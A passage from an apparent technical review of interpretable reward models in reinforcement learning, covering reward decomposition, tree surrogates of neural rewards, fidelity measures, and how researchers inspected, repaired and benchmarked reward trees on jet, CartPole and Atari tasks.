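
An algorithm can also choose the parts itself. Log Q-learning, which *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) generalises, splits rewards into positive and negative channels because it needs to take logarithms. The channels are clearly defined, but in the cup example the negative channel would include both spills and delays. MacGlashan and colleagues cite 2019 work by Grimm and Singh that learns parts an agent can obtain independently.

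Such parts need not mean anything, because the total doesn't determine them. Van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward has infinitely many decompositions. An algorithm could add an amount to one part and subtract it from another without changing the total or the agent's behaviour. Suppose it moves 6 points of the detour's advantage from the tilt part to the laptop part. The differences become +10 for the laptop and −3 for tilt, and the others stay the same. The total is still +2, but the smallest sufficient set of advantages is now the laptop alone, and tilt now counts against the detour. A neural reward with several heads has the same ambiguity if the designer fits only its total to pairwise comparisons.

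Restricting each part's inputs removes most of the freedom in how the total is split. If one part depends only on the distance to the laptop and another only on the cup's angle, and the data cover all combinations of the two, then the total determines each part up to a constant. The Hybrid Reward Architecture needs a similar separation to make each part easy to learn. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) states the condition that components depend on small, largely disjoint sets of variables, and uses one head for the task and another for grasping.

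### When the labels mislead

Usually, though, a person writes the components, and decomposition doesn't add any objectives that person left out. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates part of this work for rewards that already exist as code. A language model identifies the meaningful components and rewrites the function to return them separately. An engineer can run both versions on recorded steps to check that the new parts add up to the old reward, but this won't catch parts that the model has named wrongly.

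The component values are estimates, usually from a neural network, so a readable bar chart can contain large errors. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the agent's learned predictions may be wrong. They could catch the error in the landing bonus by comparing predictions with the rewards the agent went on to collect, but this works only for actions the agent takes. To check an RDX's values for the rejected action, an engineer has to return a simulator to the same state, force that action and then let the agent continue.

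Even exact values mislead readers when components overlap. Suppose the designer had split the laptop component into "distance from the laptop" and "distance from electronics", and the laptop is the only electronic object on the table. The original component's advantage of +4 becomes +2 for each of the new ones. Tilt, at +3, is now the largest advantage, and the smallest sufficient set grows from two components to three. The just-insufficient sum rises to 5, so speed alone no longer outweighs it, and smoothness also becomes a critical disadvantage. The arm behaves as before, but a reader who compares the bars would conclude that it takes the detour mainly to keep the cup level.

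## Approximating a trained neural reward with a tree or formula

A reward can be split into parts only if somebody wrote it as a sum. A neural reward has no such terms to separate, and an engineer who takes one over may not want to collect new comparisons to fit a readable reward from scratch. They can instead fit a small tree or formula, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs and read that.

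### Fitting the surrogate

Fitting a tree to a network is easier than fitting one to people's answers, because the network gives a reward for every state, so the algorithm doesn't have to guess which step of a run deserves the credit. Running the network also costs very little, so an engineer can use 100,000 states where a person would answer a few hundred questions. The procedure has four steps:

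1. Choose a set of states and compute the named features of each one.
2. Run the network on each state and record the reward.
3. Fit a tree or formula that predicts the recorded rewards from the features. Standard regression-tree software can do this, and a formula search can score each candidate by its error plus a penalty for length.
4. Measure fidelity on states that the fit didn't use. If it is too low, allow a larger tree or add features, and fit again.

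Suppose a network for the cup example gives rewards of −0.9, −0.8, −0.6, −0.1 and 0 when the cup is 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 cm from the laptop. The best tree with one split divides the distances at 20 cm and predicts the average reward on each side, −0.77 for near and −0.05 for far.

The tree can use only named features. If the network gives rewards of 1 and 5 to two states with identical features, any tree must give both states the same reward. The best choice is 3, which is off by 2 for each state. Growing the tree doesn't reduce this error, which suggests that the network responds to something the named features leave out.

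### Measures of fidelity

The measure that takes the least computation is the error per state, usually reported as R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the network's outputs. The one-question tree above has an R² of 0.92 on its five states. But R² also penalises differences that don't affect behaviour. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if all runs have the same length, and so does shaping in the form that Ng, Harada and Russell described, but both can make the error large.

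Gleave and others developed EPIC, a measure that compares two reward functions while ignoring their scale and any such shaping. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) note that EPIC needs a known true reward for comparison, which real tasks lack. A surrogate can be compared with the network it imitates, which is always available.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that the network and the surrogate put in the same order. It suits rewards learned from comparisons, but it ignores how much the runs differ in reward. The equal-credit rewards from the section on decision trees rank runs F, H and J in the same order as the true reward, although they give the detour almost as much reward as a delivered cup.

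Rank correlation sorts many runs by return under each reward and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the network ranks four runs A, B, C, E and the surrogate ranks them A, C, B, E, they agree on five of the six pairs. Kendall's version subtracts the share of disagreeing pairs from the share of agreeing ones, which gives 0.67. When no runs tie, it therefore carries the same information as pairwise agreement and also ignores the size of the gaps between returns.

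The measure that takes the most compute is the performance of a policy trained on the surrogate. An engineer trains one policy on the network and another on the surrogate, then scores both with the network's reward. This tests how an agent trained on the surrogate would behave. But a low score can also come from a bad training run, and a high score shows only that the two rewards lead to similar behaviour in that environment.

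### A tree that is right about 99 states in 100

Suppose the cup can be in any of 100 cells above a table. The network outputs a reward of 1 for 99 of them and 50 for one corner cell that no run in its training data visited. The surrogate is a single-leaf tree that outputs 1 everywhere.

An engineer could easily end up with this tree, because a random sample of 20 cells misses the corner 80% of the time, and the network outputs 1 for every cell in such a sample. If the sample included the corner, the squared error would be so large that the algorithm would split the corner off at once, provided it had a feature that separated the corner from the other cells and its settings allowed a leaf with a single state.

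Suppose an agent trains on the network's reward in runs of ten steps. It spends three steps on ordinary cells, reaches the corner and stays there for the other seven. The network gives this run a return of 3 + 7 × 50 = 353, while the tree predicts 10.

| Measure | All 100 cells, counted equally | The ten steps of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| States where the tree matches the network | 99% | 30% |
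| Average error per state | 0.49 | 34.3 |

Both columns describe the same tree and the same network. Written out, agreement per state is

$$F(\mu) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat R(s) = R(s)\big]$$

where $R$ is the network, $\hat R$ is the surrogate, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of the test set that state $s$ makes up. A fidelity of 99% therefore means little until the reader knows $\mu$.

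Measures based on whole runs depend on the test set in the same way. Suppose an engineer tests on 20 runs by a random policy and one of them crosses the corner for a single step. The network gives that run a higher return than the other 19, while the tree gives all 20 the same return. The two still agree on 171 of the 190 pairs, or 90%, if a tie under both counts as agreement. If no run crosses the corner, they agree on every pair. Either way, the rank correlation is undefined because the tree's returns are all equal. Measuring policy performance exposes the problem. An agent trained on the tree has no reason to prefer any cell, and if it wanders evenly over the table, it collects about 15 per run from the network's reward instead of 353.

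The surrogate's errors on rare states are likely to matter, because an agent in training moves towards the states with the highest reward, however rare they were in the data. The test set should therefore include states visited by a policy trained on the network and by one trained on the surrogate, since the latter moves towards states where the surrogate's reward is too high. The engineer can run the network on these new states, add them to the data and refit the tree. DAgger, a method for training a policy to imitate an expert, uses a similar loop in which the expert labels the states that the imitator reaches.

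### Evidence on reward functions

Few researchers have fitted surrogates to rewards. Michaud and colleagues say the closest work to their own is a 2019 paper by Russell and Santos, who fitted decision trees to a given reward function. They then ranked the features across the whole environment by Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on each feature improve the tree's fit, and in individual states with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations).

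LIME fits a separate simple model around a single input. It runs the opaque model on altered copies of the input, gives each copy a weight, and trains the simple model on the weighted results (*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, 2026). For the cup, an engineer could take one state beside the laptop, vary the distance, tilt and height slightly many times, and fit a weighted sum to the network's outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. The simple model needs enough capacity to follow the network's behaviour around that input.

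Russell and Santos claimed that people can trust the features as an explanation if their importance ranking for individual states correlates well with their ranking for the whole environment. But this test compares two simplified models. In the table example, the one-leaf tree gives every feature an importance of zero, and so does a local model around almost any cell. A local model around the corner would reveal the jump from 1 to 50, but the engineer would have to know to look there.

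Michaud and colleagues examined reward networks directly because, they argue, a simplified model may miss a reward function's failures. They fitted no surrogates, but one of their networks shows how a surrogate could go wrong. They trained this network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block that appears at random in one of two corners. On ordinary moves, the network's outputs closely matched the true reward, but it had learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible after the move and 0 when one was. The two rules give the same output on ordinary moves because the agent covers the block when it reaches it.

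A tree with the feature "agent is on the goal" would match this network almost perfectly but show a rule the network doesn't use. Adding states from a trained policy wouldn't help, since that policy walks to the goal. Michaud and colleagues found the real rule by building inputs by hand. The network's output was close to 1 when they removed the goal block, even though the agent had reached nothing. It was close to 0 when they added a second block, even though the agent had just reached one of the two.

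Michaud and colleagues then ran the network in a grid with goals in both corners. It output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values otherwise, whereas the true rewards were 1 and 0. An agent trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. Neither the large errors nor the good performance can safely be assumed to hold in other environments. The researchers imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The network would reward the agent for touching it, but the agent would earn no true reward.

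In a 2022 review, Bewley and colleagues mention Russell and Santos, Michaud and colleagues, and a method by Jenner and Gleave that transforms a reward into a simpler one. Kalra and Brown suggested a more direct test for future work. They would take neural rewards known to cause unintended behaviour and distil them into soft trees by training the trees on the networks' outputs, rather than directly on comparisons as they had done before. A brief search in October 2026 found no paper that had done this, though it could have missed one. There seem to be no published figures for how faithfully a readable tree can reproduce a large reward network.

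### What happens when researchers distil policies

The nearest evidence comes from policies, which researchers have distilled into trees many times. Marton and colleagues measured the loss from this conversion with Cohen's d, the drop in average score from the trained model to the readable version, divided by the spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 count as large. They tested the conversions on several tasks, including the spacecraft-landing and pole-swinging problems from earlier sections.

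| Policy | Cohen's d, all tasks | Lunar Lander score | Pendulum score | Average nodes and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.306 | 241 | −191 | – |
| Tree distilled from the network, depth 5 | 3.449 | −197 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
| Tree distilled from the network, depth 8 | 2.527 | −150 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Soft tree converted to a hard one | 3.126 | −221 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Hard tree trained directly (SYMPOL) | −0.019 | −57 | −323 | 50.5 |

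The depth-8 trees lost less performance than the depth-5 trees but were almost five times as large. According to Marton and colleagues, VIPER, an earlier distillation method, uses trees of 1,000 nodes, which are better suited to automatic verification than to reading. SYMPOL, their method for training a hard tree from the start, needs no conversion, but its policy was still far worse than the network at landing the spacecraft. Distillation worked on some tasks, however. In a grid world where the agent fetches a key to open a door, the network scored 0.963 and the depth-5 tree 0.958. Marton and colleagues attribute such successes to simpler dynamics and a lack of randomness.

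Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compared fidelity with performance directly. They recorded 1,000 runs by each trained policy, fitted several simple models to its choices, and defined fidelity as the share of states where the simple model picks the same action. For one Lunar Lander policy, trained with an algorithm called DQN, the two measures pointed in opposite directions:

| Surrogate | Same action as the policy | Share of the policy's return |
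|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

They therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the policy, but a surrogate that earns twice the policy's return is behaving differently, so it explains that policy poorly. The same distinction applies to rewards. Scoring an agent trained on the surrogate with the network's reward measures how well the surrogate imitates the network, while scoring it with the true reward, where one exists, measures how good the surrogate is as a reward. If the 50 in the corner is a mistake, the flat tree is a better reward than the network, even though it describes the network less accurately.

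Qian and colleagues also report a real example of the flat tree. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent trained with the A2C algorithm chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with one leaf matched it perfectly. They point out that this result carries no information. Their published Lunar Lander trees have a different problem. They pruned the diagrams to three levels but computed the scores with the full trees, so the diagrams show only a simplified version of the surrogate.

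*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) uses the network's estimates of how good each action is to choose the tree that earns the most reward, rather than the one that matches the most actions. The paper reports better performance and closer agreement with the original policy. A reward surrogate could similarly give more weight to states where an error would change what the agent does.

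These results don't apply directly to rewards. Some failures are specific to policies. For example, Qian and colleagues' worst surrogate was a linear regression that predicted the number of an action and rounded it, and a reward needs no rounding. But rewards are harder in another way, because training pushes an agent toward states where the distilled reward overestimates the original, whereas a distilled policy only drifts by accident into states where it is wrong.

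### Reading the surrogate while the agent uses the network

The main advantage of a surrogate is that engineers can leave the network in place, so the agent loses no performance. They can fit the surrogate without collecting new human feedback, and can make one tree for the whole environment and more detailed ones for particular situations.

But the agent still optimises the network, so it goes to the corner whatever the tree shows. Training the agent on the tree instead removes this mismatch, but may reduce performance, as distilling the policies did. Rudin would avoid the problem by not using an opaque model.

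A surrogate can still reveal a fault. If the tree has a leaf that rewards tilting the cup, the engineer can run the network on a few tilted cups to see whether it does the same. A tree with no suspicious leaf is much weaker evidence that the network is sound, because the fault may lie in states left out of the fit. An engineer could also run both models during training and stop whenever their rewards differ by more than a set amount. With a limit of 10, this check would stop the agent the first time it entered the corner, where the network gives 50 and the tree gives 1. It would miss any error the tree had copied from the network.

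## Inspecting a fitted reward and correcting it

An engineer who trains the agent on a readable reward can inspect the rule that the agent optimises, instead of an imitation of it. Published inspections of trees each use some of the following steps:

1. List the features that the reward uses, and any that it should use but doesn't.
2. Compare each threshold and sign with the intended task.
3. Count the data behind each part of the reward.
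4. Trace suspect values to the comparisons that produced them.
5. Train an agent on the reward and test it outside the conditions that produced the data.
6. Correct the reward, refit it and inspect it again.

Steps 1 and 2 need only the reward and a clear idea of the task. Step 5 comes late because it needs a full training run.

### Features and thresholds

The most detailed example is a tree that Bewley and colleagues fitted for Chase, the task in which a jet has to follow another jet that turns at random. An oracle answered the 1,000 comparisons using the formula

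$$R = -\big(|d - 20| + 10\,\theta + 5\,\rho + 100\,[\text{altitude} < 50]\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the jets, $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of the agent's nose and the other jet, and $\rho$ is how far the agent has rolled to one side. The last term subtracts 100 at every step below an altitude of 50. The algorithm received only the answers and 30 candidate features. Of the ten trees, the one with the best-performing agent had 17 leaves.

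| What the oracle wanted | What the tree contains |
|---|---|
| Stay above an altitude of 50 | A low reward below exactly 50 |
| Keep a distance of 20 | No distance threshold lower than 43.3 |
| Keep the other jet in sight | Higher rewards for smaller angles |
| Fly upright | Rules on roll that broadly match |
| Nothing else | Rules on other features, such as closing speed |

The lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so the distance rules give the same reward at 5, 20 and 40 units, whereas the oracle subtracts 15, 0 and 20 points respectively. Under the oracle, a 20-step flight that stays at 40 units instead of 20 loses 400 points, as much as four steps below the altitude limit. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few of the comparisons depended on this distinction, and suggest choosing pairs more deliberately to reveal it.

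They interpret the extra features as causal confusion, which means rewarding something that merely accompanies good behaviour. But an extra feature isn't always a fault. A penalty on closing speed, which is positive when the gap between the jets is growing, could help the agent by rewarding progress before it gets close. An agent trained on this tree scored slightly higher on the oracle's formula than an agent trained on the formula itself (an oracle regret ratio of −0.011), and it broke the altitude limit in only 8 of 500 flights.

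A missing feature is harder to notice in a tree than an unexpected one. In RoboCar, the driving task with four obstacles, the true reward subtracts 0.1 for every step in which the car touches an obstacle. The designer had included contact among the features available to the tree, unlike tilt in the cup example. But the faulty tree that rewarded facing away from the goal used only the car's vertical position, distance from the goal and bearing. Bewley and Lecue point out that splitting on contact would have been the right way to separate the good runs from those that got stuck. They suspect that the algorithm didn't choose it because the 62 people who supplied the comparisons did not penalise contact consistently enough.

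### How much data is behind each leaf

In the Chase tree, leaf 13 holds one step from the eighth-best flight of 200. The two jets were more than 73 units apart at that step, so the oracle subtracted at least 53 points for distance alone. Equal credit still gives the leaf a high reward.

A measure of uncertainty can hide this problem. The original version of the tree algorithm estimates the variance of a leaf's reward from how much the leaf's steps differ in worth. A leaf with only one step therefore has an estimated variance of 0 and appears to be the most certain in the tree.

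Counting steps can also overstate the evidence. The leaf for low altitude holds 30 steps, but they come from four flights, and all the steps in a flight share the same estimated return. The leaf's reward is therefore an average of four estimated returns. The number of flights is a better guide to how much the reward might change with more data.

Leaf 16 has plenty of data but covers states that differ too much. The oracle's rewards for steps in this leaf vary widely, and several are very low. Bewley and colleagues think an ideal tree would split the leaf again, perhaps at the altitude limit. They could see the spread only by plotting the tree's rewards against the oracle's. The two sets of rewards had a correlation of 0.903 over all recorded flights. Without an oracle, an engineer could show a person several states from one leaf and ask whether they are equally good.

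### From a suspect value to its causes

An engineer can trace a leaf's reward to the answers behind it, as Bewley and colleagues did with the 49 comparisons for the low-altitude leaf. They suggest looking first at flights that appear more than once, such as flight 28, which the oracle preferred to both flight 18 and flight 48.

One can also trace a run back to the rules that scored it. Bewley and colleagues did this for flight 191, one of the few that went below the altitude limit. Its 20 steps fell into four leaves. The reward rose over the first 16 steps as the distance dropped to between 43.3 and 73, then fell sharply when the aircraft went below an altitude of 50. Each change in the reward corresponds to a rule the aircraft had just satisfied or broken.

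For each of the 1,000 runs in a RoboCar agent's training history, Bewley and Lecue counted the steps spent in each leaf and multiplied the counts by the leaf rewards. This shows how much each leaf contributed to the agent's score at every stage, whereas an ordinary learning curve would show only the total. By run 50 the agent had learned to avoid two leaves with negative rewards. After that it explored little and mostly collected moderate rewards from two other leaves. Its visits to the goal leaf peaked around run 700 and then declined.

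### Silent misalignment in CartPole

A reward can also be wrong in a region where there are no data to trace. For example, Kalra and Brown's CartPole tree lacks a boundary for the cart's position. They fitted the tree, which had three questions and four leaves, to 2,000 comparisons of 20-step clips. They removed the signal that normally ends a run when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, because the length of a run would have revealed part of the true reward.

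They tested agents from the usual starting positions near the centre and from positions 2.35 to 2.45 units from it, around the limit of 2.4. The best possible score is 200. Each figure is an average over ten training runs with 100 tests each.

| Reward used in training | Start near the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
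| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The score of 172 shows that an agent can recover from the edge if its reward encourages it to. Agents trained on the learned rewards kept the pole up while the cart left the permitted range. The neural network's 20.7 is higher than the trees' scores only because its results varied a lot, and the average of the middle half was 8.8, about the same as for the trees. Its lower score from the centre arose because three of the ten agents seem to have lost skills they had already learned.

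Kalra and Brown could see the missing boundary in the tree's diagram, but this advantage over the neural reward is smaller in CartPole than it would be in a task with many inputs. The CartPole reward has only two inputs, position and angle, so an engineer could plot the neural network's output for every combination of them and see that it hardly changes at a position of 2.4. Chase has 30 features, which is too many for a similar plot.

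### Two Atari games

Kalra and Brown also describe their Breakout reward as silently misaligned. In this game the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks and scores for each brick it hits. Their synthetic traces showed that the tree's first node separated frames with many missing bricks from frames with few. They found no sign that any node detected a ball hitting a brick.

The two rules usually encourage the same play, since an agent has to hit bricks to increase the number missing. But a reward for missing bricks counts every missing brick again at each step, so an agent that stops hitting bricks still collects it. Clearing the whole wall in Breakout brings up a new wall and resets the number of missing bricks to zero, so an agent that pursued this reward well enough would have a reason to leave the last brick standing. The agents in the experiment, with average scores of 20 to 84,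 were far too weak for this to matter.

The fault in Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, was visible in the trained agents' behaviour. They moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. One node of the tree gave the highest reward, 1, to frames in which the player seemed about to hit an enemy, and 0 to frames with a yellow flash, which appears when an enemy is destroyed. Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and they think the tree had linked the flash to dying.

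The flash only partly explains this behaviour. A reader who knew that the tree rewarded the moment before a hit might have predicted an agent that shoots constantly. Agents trained on T-REX, a neural reward fitted to preferences over game footage, also hid at the edge without firing, and their reward had no tree nodes to inspect for the flash. The cause may therefore lie in the preference comparisons. To test the flash explanation, an engineer would have to correct how the tree treats the flash and retrain the agents.

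### Readers who already knew the answer

The researchers in all these cases knew what the reward should have been. Bewley and colleagues printed the oracle's formula under the Chase tree. Kalra and Brown wrote the CartPole rule and expected the data to be biased, and the scoring rules of the Atari games are public. These cases show that people can see faults in such rewards when they know the correct one, but not that they would notice the faults otherwise. A pilot might know that 43.3 is too far away, but an engineer unfamiliar with flying would have no reason to question it.

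RoboCar comes closer to ordinary use. Bewley and Lecue began with agents that sometimes ignored the goal, and used the tree to find out why. But they also knew the true reward and had already seen from the agents' behaviour that something was wrong.

A fairer test would give people a set of trees, some with planted faults, without saying which, and record how many faults they find and how many false alarms they raise. False alarms matter because a reader who treated every unexpected feature as a fault would reject the Chase tree for using closing speed, although its agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. Sanneman and Shah's 2022 study of reward explanations used measures centred on the human reader and could be a model for this test. Bewley and colleagues leave tests with real aircraft experts to future work.

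### Changing a leaf or a threshold by hand

A tree is easy to edit. In the cup tree, steps within 20 cm of the laptop earn 0.11 and all other steps earn 0.78. An engineer who thinks this penalty is too mild can replace the 0.11 with −1. The predicted return of run A stays at 7.75, while B's drops from 5.11 to 0.65 and C's from 1.14 to −10. The order of the runs stays the same, as it would for any value below 0.78. If the engineer typed 1 by mistake, the order would reverse and all three comparisons would come out wrong. Recounting the errors after an edit is therefore a quick way to check the direction of the penalty, but it doesn't show whether the penalty is the right size.

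The edit also disappears at the next refit, when the revised algorithm regrows the tree and equal credit resets the value to 0.11. To keep the change, the engineer has to reapply it after each fit or add comparisons that lead the algorithm to the edited value.

*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which patches a learned reward that a policy then optimises, notes that an edit can add requirements that are absent from the training data or conflict with it. Such an edit doesn't correct an error in the model. The CartPole boundary would be an example. An engineer could put two questions at the top of the tree that give a reward of 0 when the cart is beyond 2.4 on either side. Refitting on the original comparisons is unlikely to produce that rule, because they contain almost no carts at the edge. For the same reason, almost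 none of them would contradict it.

The paper's closest precedent is a method for editing large models that freezes the original model and stores corrections beside it, each applying only to inputs that resemble a stored example. A leaf in a tree also covers a limited region of inputs, but that region has to match the fault, and in Beam Rider it may not. If an engineer raised the reward for the yellow flash from 0 to 1, the agent would probably also earn it for losing a life, because the screen flashes then too. The tree needs a new split that separates the two flashes before the edit can work. With soft output, the edit would also affect other frames, adding 0.1 to the reward for a frame with a 10% chance of reaching the edited leaf.

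Kalra and Brown leave repairing misaligned trees to future work. They suggest adjusting the leaves and nodes using human feedback, or asking people to annotate a small amount of data with the features that matter. MacGlashan and colleagues did test an edit to a decomposed reward, in which they gradually phased in the walker's penalty for falling.

### Adding evidence

In their second attempt at LunarLander and FoodLava, Bewley and Lecue spread the comparisons over more of training. This is the closest thing to a published before-and-after test of a corrected reward tree. The algorithm chose the pairs to compare, rather than the person.

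An engineer who has found a specific fault can collect new comparisons that target it. For Chase, the engineer could simulate pairs of flights that differ only in whether the agent stays 20 or 40 units behind the other jet. A few pairs may not be enough, because an extra leaf has to correct about 0.5% of the comparisons to survive pruning. Suppose there are already 1,000 comparisons and a new threshold at 30 would correct only the new answers. With three new answers, the threshold corrects 3 of 1,003 comparisons, or 0.3%, and the algorithm prunes it. With six, it survives. An engineer who sees no change after a handful of answers might wrongly conclude that the tree can't represent the distinction.

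In a weighted sum, the equivalent fault is a weight that the demonstrations left undetermined. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) collects extra demonstrations aimed at such weights. It uses the maximum-entropy formula with an additional factor $\beta_i$ for each feature, which describes how well a set of demonstrations reflects the person's preference about that feature:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\sum_i \beta_i w_i \Phi_i(\xi)}}{Z(w,\beta)}$$

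The slope of the log-probability with respect to $w_i$ is $\beta_i$ times the difference between the demonstrated total and the model's expected total. If the person paid no attention to tilt, $\beta_i$ for tilt is 0, so the slope is 0 and the original demonstrations don't change the weight. Extra demonstrations in which the person attends to tilt have a larger $\beta_i$ and can change it. Without $\beta_i$ as a separate factor, careless handling of the cup would count as evidence that the person doesn't mind spills.

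### Learning a correction

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a reward that somebody wrote by hand and learns a term $g$ to add to it:

$$r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + g(s,a)$$

The method fits $g$ to comparisons. A penalty pulls $g$ towards zero on pairs that the hand-written reward $\hat r$ already ranks correctly, and another part of the loss concentrates on the pairs that $\hat r$ ranks wrongly. To find useful pairs, the method compares the current agent with a reference policy, such as an earlier version of the system.

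Suppose the hand-written cup reward is −0.5 per close step, and a person prefers an upright run with one close step to a run with no close steps and ten tilted ones. The hand-written reward gives the preferred run −0.5 and the other run 0, so it ranks them in the wrong order. If $g$ subtracts 0.1 for each tilted step, the second run falls to −1 and the order is correct. In runs A, B and C, which the old reward ranks correctly, $g$ stays close to 0.

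The penalty relies on the assumption that a reward which ranks two runs correctly also scores their individual steps correctly. The equal-credit rewards for runs F, H and J are a counterexample, where the penalty would help preserve the detour's excess reward. The penalty weakens as training continues, so the method can still learn the true reward when the assumption fails. According to the paper's abstract, the method needs far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

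Whether the repaired reward is still readable depends on $g$. If $g$ is a neural network, the engineer can read the original rule but not the changes to it. A small tree fitted to the same comparisons would keep the correction readable, and each leaf would show where the hand-written reward was too high or too low.

### Removing a feature

When a reward uses an irrelevant feature, the simplest repair seems to be removing it. Bewley and colleagues cite a finding by Tien and others that larger reward models are more prone to causal confusion, which is a reason to prefer small trees and may be a reason to give them fewer features. But a feature correlated with the removed one can take its place. If an engineer removed vertical position from the RoboCar features, a tree refitted to the same runs could reward a large horizontal position instead, since most successful runs went to goals on the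 right. Adding runs with goals in all directions would remove the correlation.

Removing closing speed from the Chase reward requires more caution, since this feature may help the agent learn. An engineer could fit one tree with it and one without, train several agents on each, and test both groups at distances and altitudes that the original flights rarely reached. If both groups do equally well, the smaller tree is better because there is less to check.

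## What a readable reward costs in performance

A smaller tree leaves less to check, but an agent trained on it may perform worse than one trained on a neural reward fitted to the same data. Bewley and colleagues measured this drop in performance for trees on the three jet tasks, and Kalra and Brown measured it for soft trees on two Atari games. In January 2026, Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE's code with two neural methods that learn from demonstrations.

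| Task | Readable reward | Neural reward | Measure | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.120 | 0.000 | Median oracle regret ratio (lower is better) | Trees with about 20 leaves; 1,000 oracle comparisons over 200 flights; 10 repeats |
| Chase | 0.040 | −0.030 | Same | Same |
| Land | 0.050 | 0.014 | Same | Same |
| Breakout | 29.3 | 48.9 | Average score of the middle half of results | Best of four soft-tree settings; existing comparisons of recorded games; 10 training runs |
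| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 254.9 | Same | Same |
| Hopper | 97% | 93% | Share of the return from training on the true reward | Better of two code rewards against better of two neural methods with 200 demonstrations; 5 training runs |
| Walker | 83% | 79% | Same | Same |
| Ant | 98% | 88% | Same | Same |
| Humanoid | 92% | 101% | Same | Same |

The readable reward did worse on six of the nine tasks. The gap is small on Land and large on both Atari games.

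### The jet tasks

If $J$ is an agent's average return under the oracle's formula, the oracle regret ratio is

$$\text{ORR} = \frac{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{learned}}}{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

The subscripts stand for an agent that uses the oracle's formula as its reward, one that uses the learned reward, and one that acts at random. If they score −400, −640 and −2,400 per flight, the ratio is 240/2,000 = 0.12, the tree's median on Follow.

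Bewley and colleagues kept the agent, the oracle and the choice of pairs the same and changed only the reward model. The neural reward had three layers of 256 units, or roughly 140,000 parameters, while a tree with 20 leaves has 19 thresholds and 20 rewards. The best of the ten trees had a ratio of 0.057 on Follow and −0.011 on Chase, both worse than the neural median. The best tree was slightly better than the neural median only on Land, at 0.011 compared with 0.014.

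The ratio can fall below 0 because the planning agent doesn't find the exact best plan. At each step it draws 20 random sequences of ten actions, keeps the five with the highest predicted reward, shifts its sampling towards them, and repeats this ten times. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may be better shaped, making good plans easier to find.

Differences in ratio can be hard to see in the flights. Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights for the best repeat of each model. On Follow, the tree's flights looked almost the same as the neural reward's, although their ratios were 0.057 and −0.010. On Land, the tree's agent descended gradually and usually kept its nose level, as the oracle's agent did, but its roll angle varied more.

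### Fewer comparisons and less reliable judges

The main experiments used an oracle that never made mistakes. Bewley and colleagues then repeated them with fewer comparisons, fewer flights, random errors in the answers, and an oracle that gave more weight to the end of a flight, running each setting five times. Neither kind of reward model lost much with a quarter of the data (250 comparisons or 50 flights). Both held up until the oracle gave the wrong answer about 20% of the time. Neural rewards stayed ahead in most settings, but the gap tended to narrow as conditions got harder, except in the ranking of flights under random errors.

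The random errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so most of them fell on pairs that were nearly equal. Mistakes on close pairs do little harm, and more data averages them out. People also make consistent mistakes, such as the survey participants' uneven attention to obstacle contact in RoboCar, and more answers from the same people don't remove those. Of the four tests, only the one whose oracle favoured the end of a flight included a consistent bias.

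### Atari

For each game, Kalra and Brown trained soft trees with and without the penalty on unbalanced nodes, and used each tree with both soft and hard output. They compared these trees with T-REX's neural reward. Every agent trained for 10 million steps, and each figure comes from ten training runs with 100 games each.

| Reward | Breakout, mean | Breakout, middle half | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, middle half |
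|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft output | 20.2 | 12.8 | 237.2 | 94.9 |
| Hard output | 50.0 | 16.6 | 189.4 | 64.1 |
| Soft output, penalty | 83.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Hard output, penalty | 51.5 | 15.0 | 107.6 | 7.6 |
| T-REX | 58.3 | 48.9 | 323.1 | 254.9 |

In Breakout, the soft tree with the penalty has a higher mean than T-REX but a much lower average over the middle half of results, so a typical run did worse than a typical T-REX run. For both figures to be correct, the top quarter of the tree's results must have averaged at least 246, so a few very good results account for most of its mean.

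The scores of 29.3 and 94.9 in the first table also overstate the trees' performance, because one was reached with the penalty and the other without it. An engineer who had to choose one setting in advance would have reached middle-half scores of 26% of T-REX's in Breakout and 37% in Beam Rider without the penalty, or 60% and 12% with it. Both scores in the table are also for soft output. With hard output, which is more readable, the best trees reached 34% and 25% of T-REX's scores.

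Beam Rider is a poor test of either method because neither reward led the agents to fire. On simpler problems, Kalra and Brown's trees lost little or no performance. They matched or beat the neural reward in CartPole from the usual starting positions, and trees with the better kind of leaf came close to it on the grids of handwritten digits.

### Code against neural imitation

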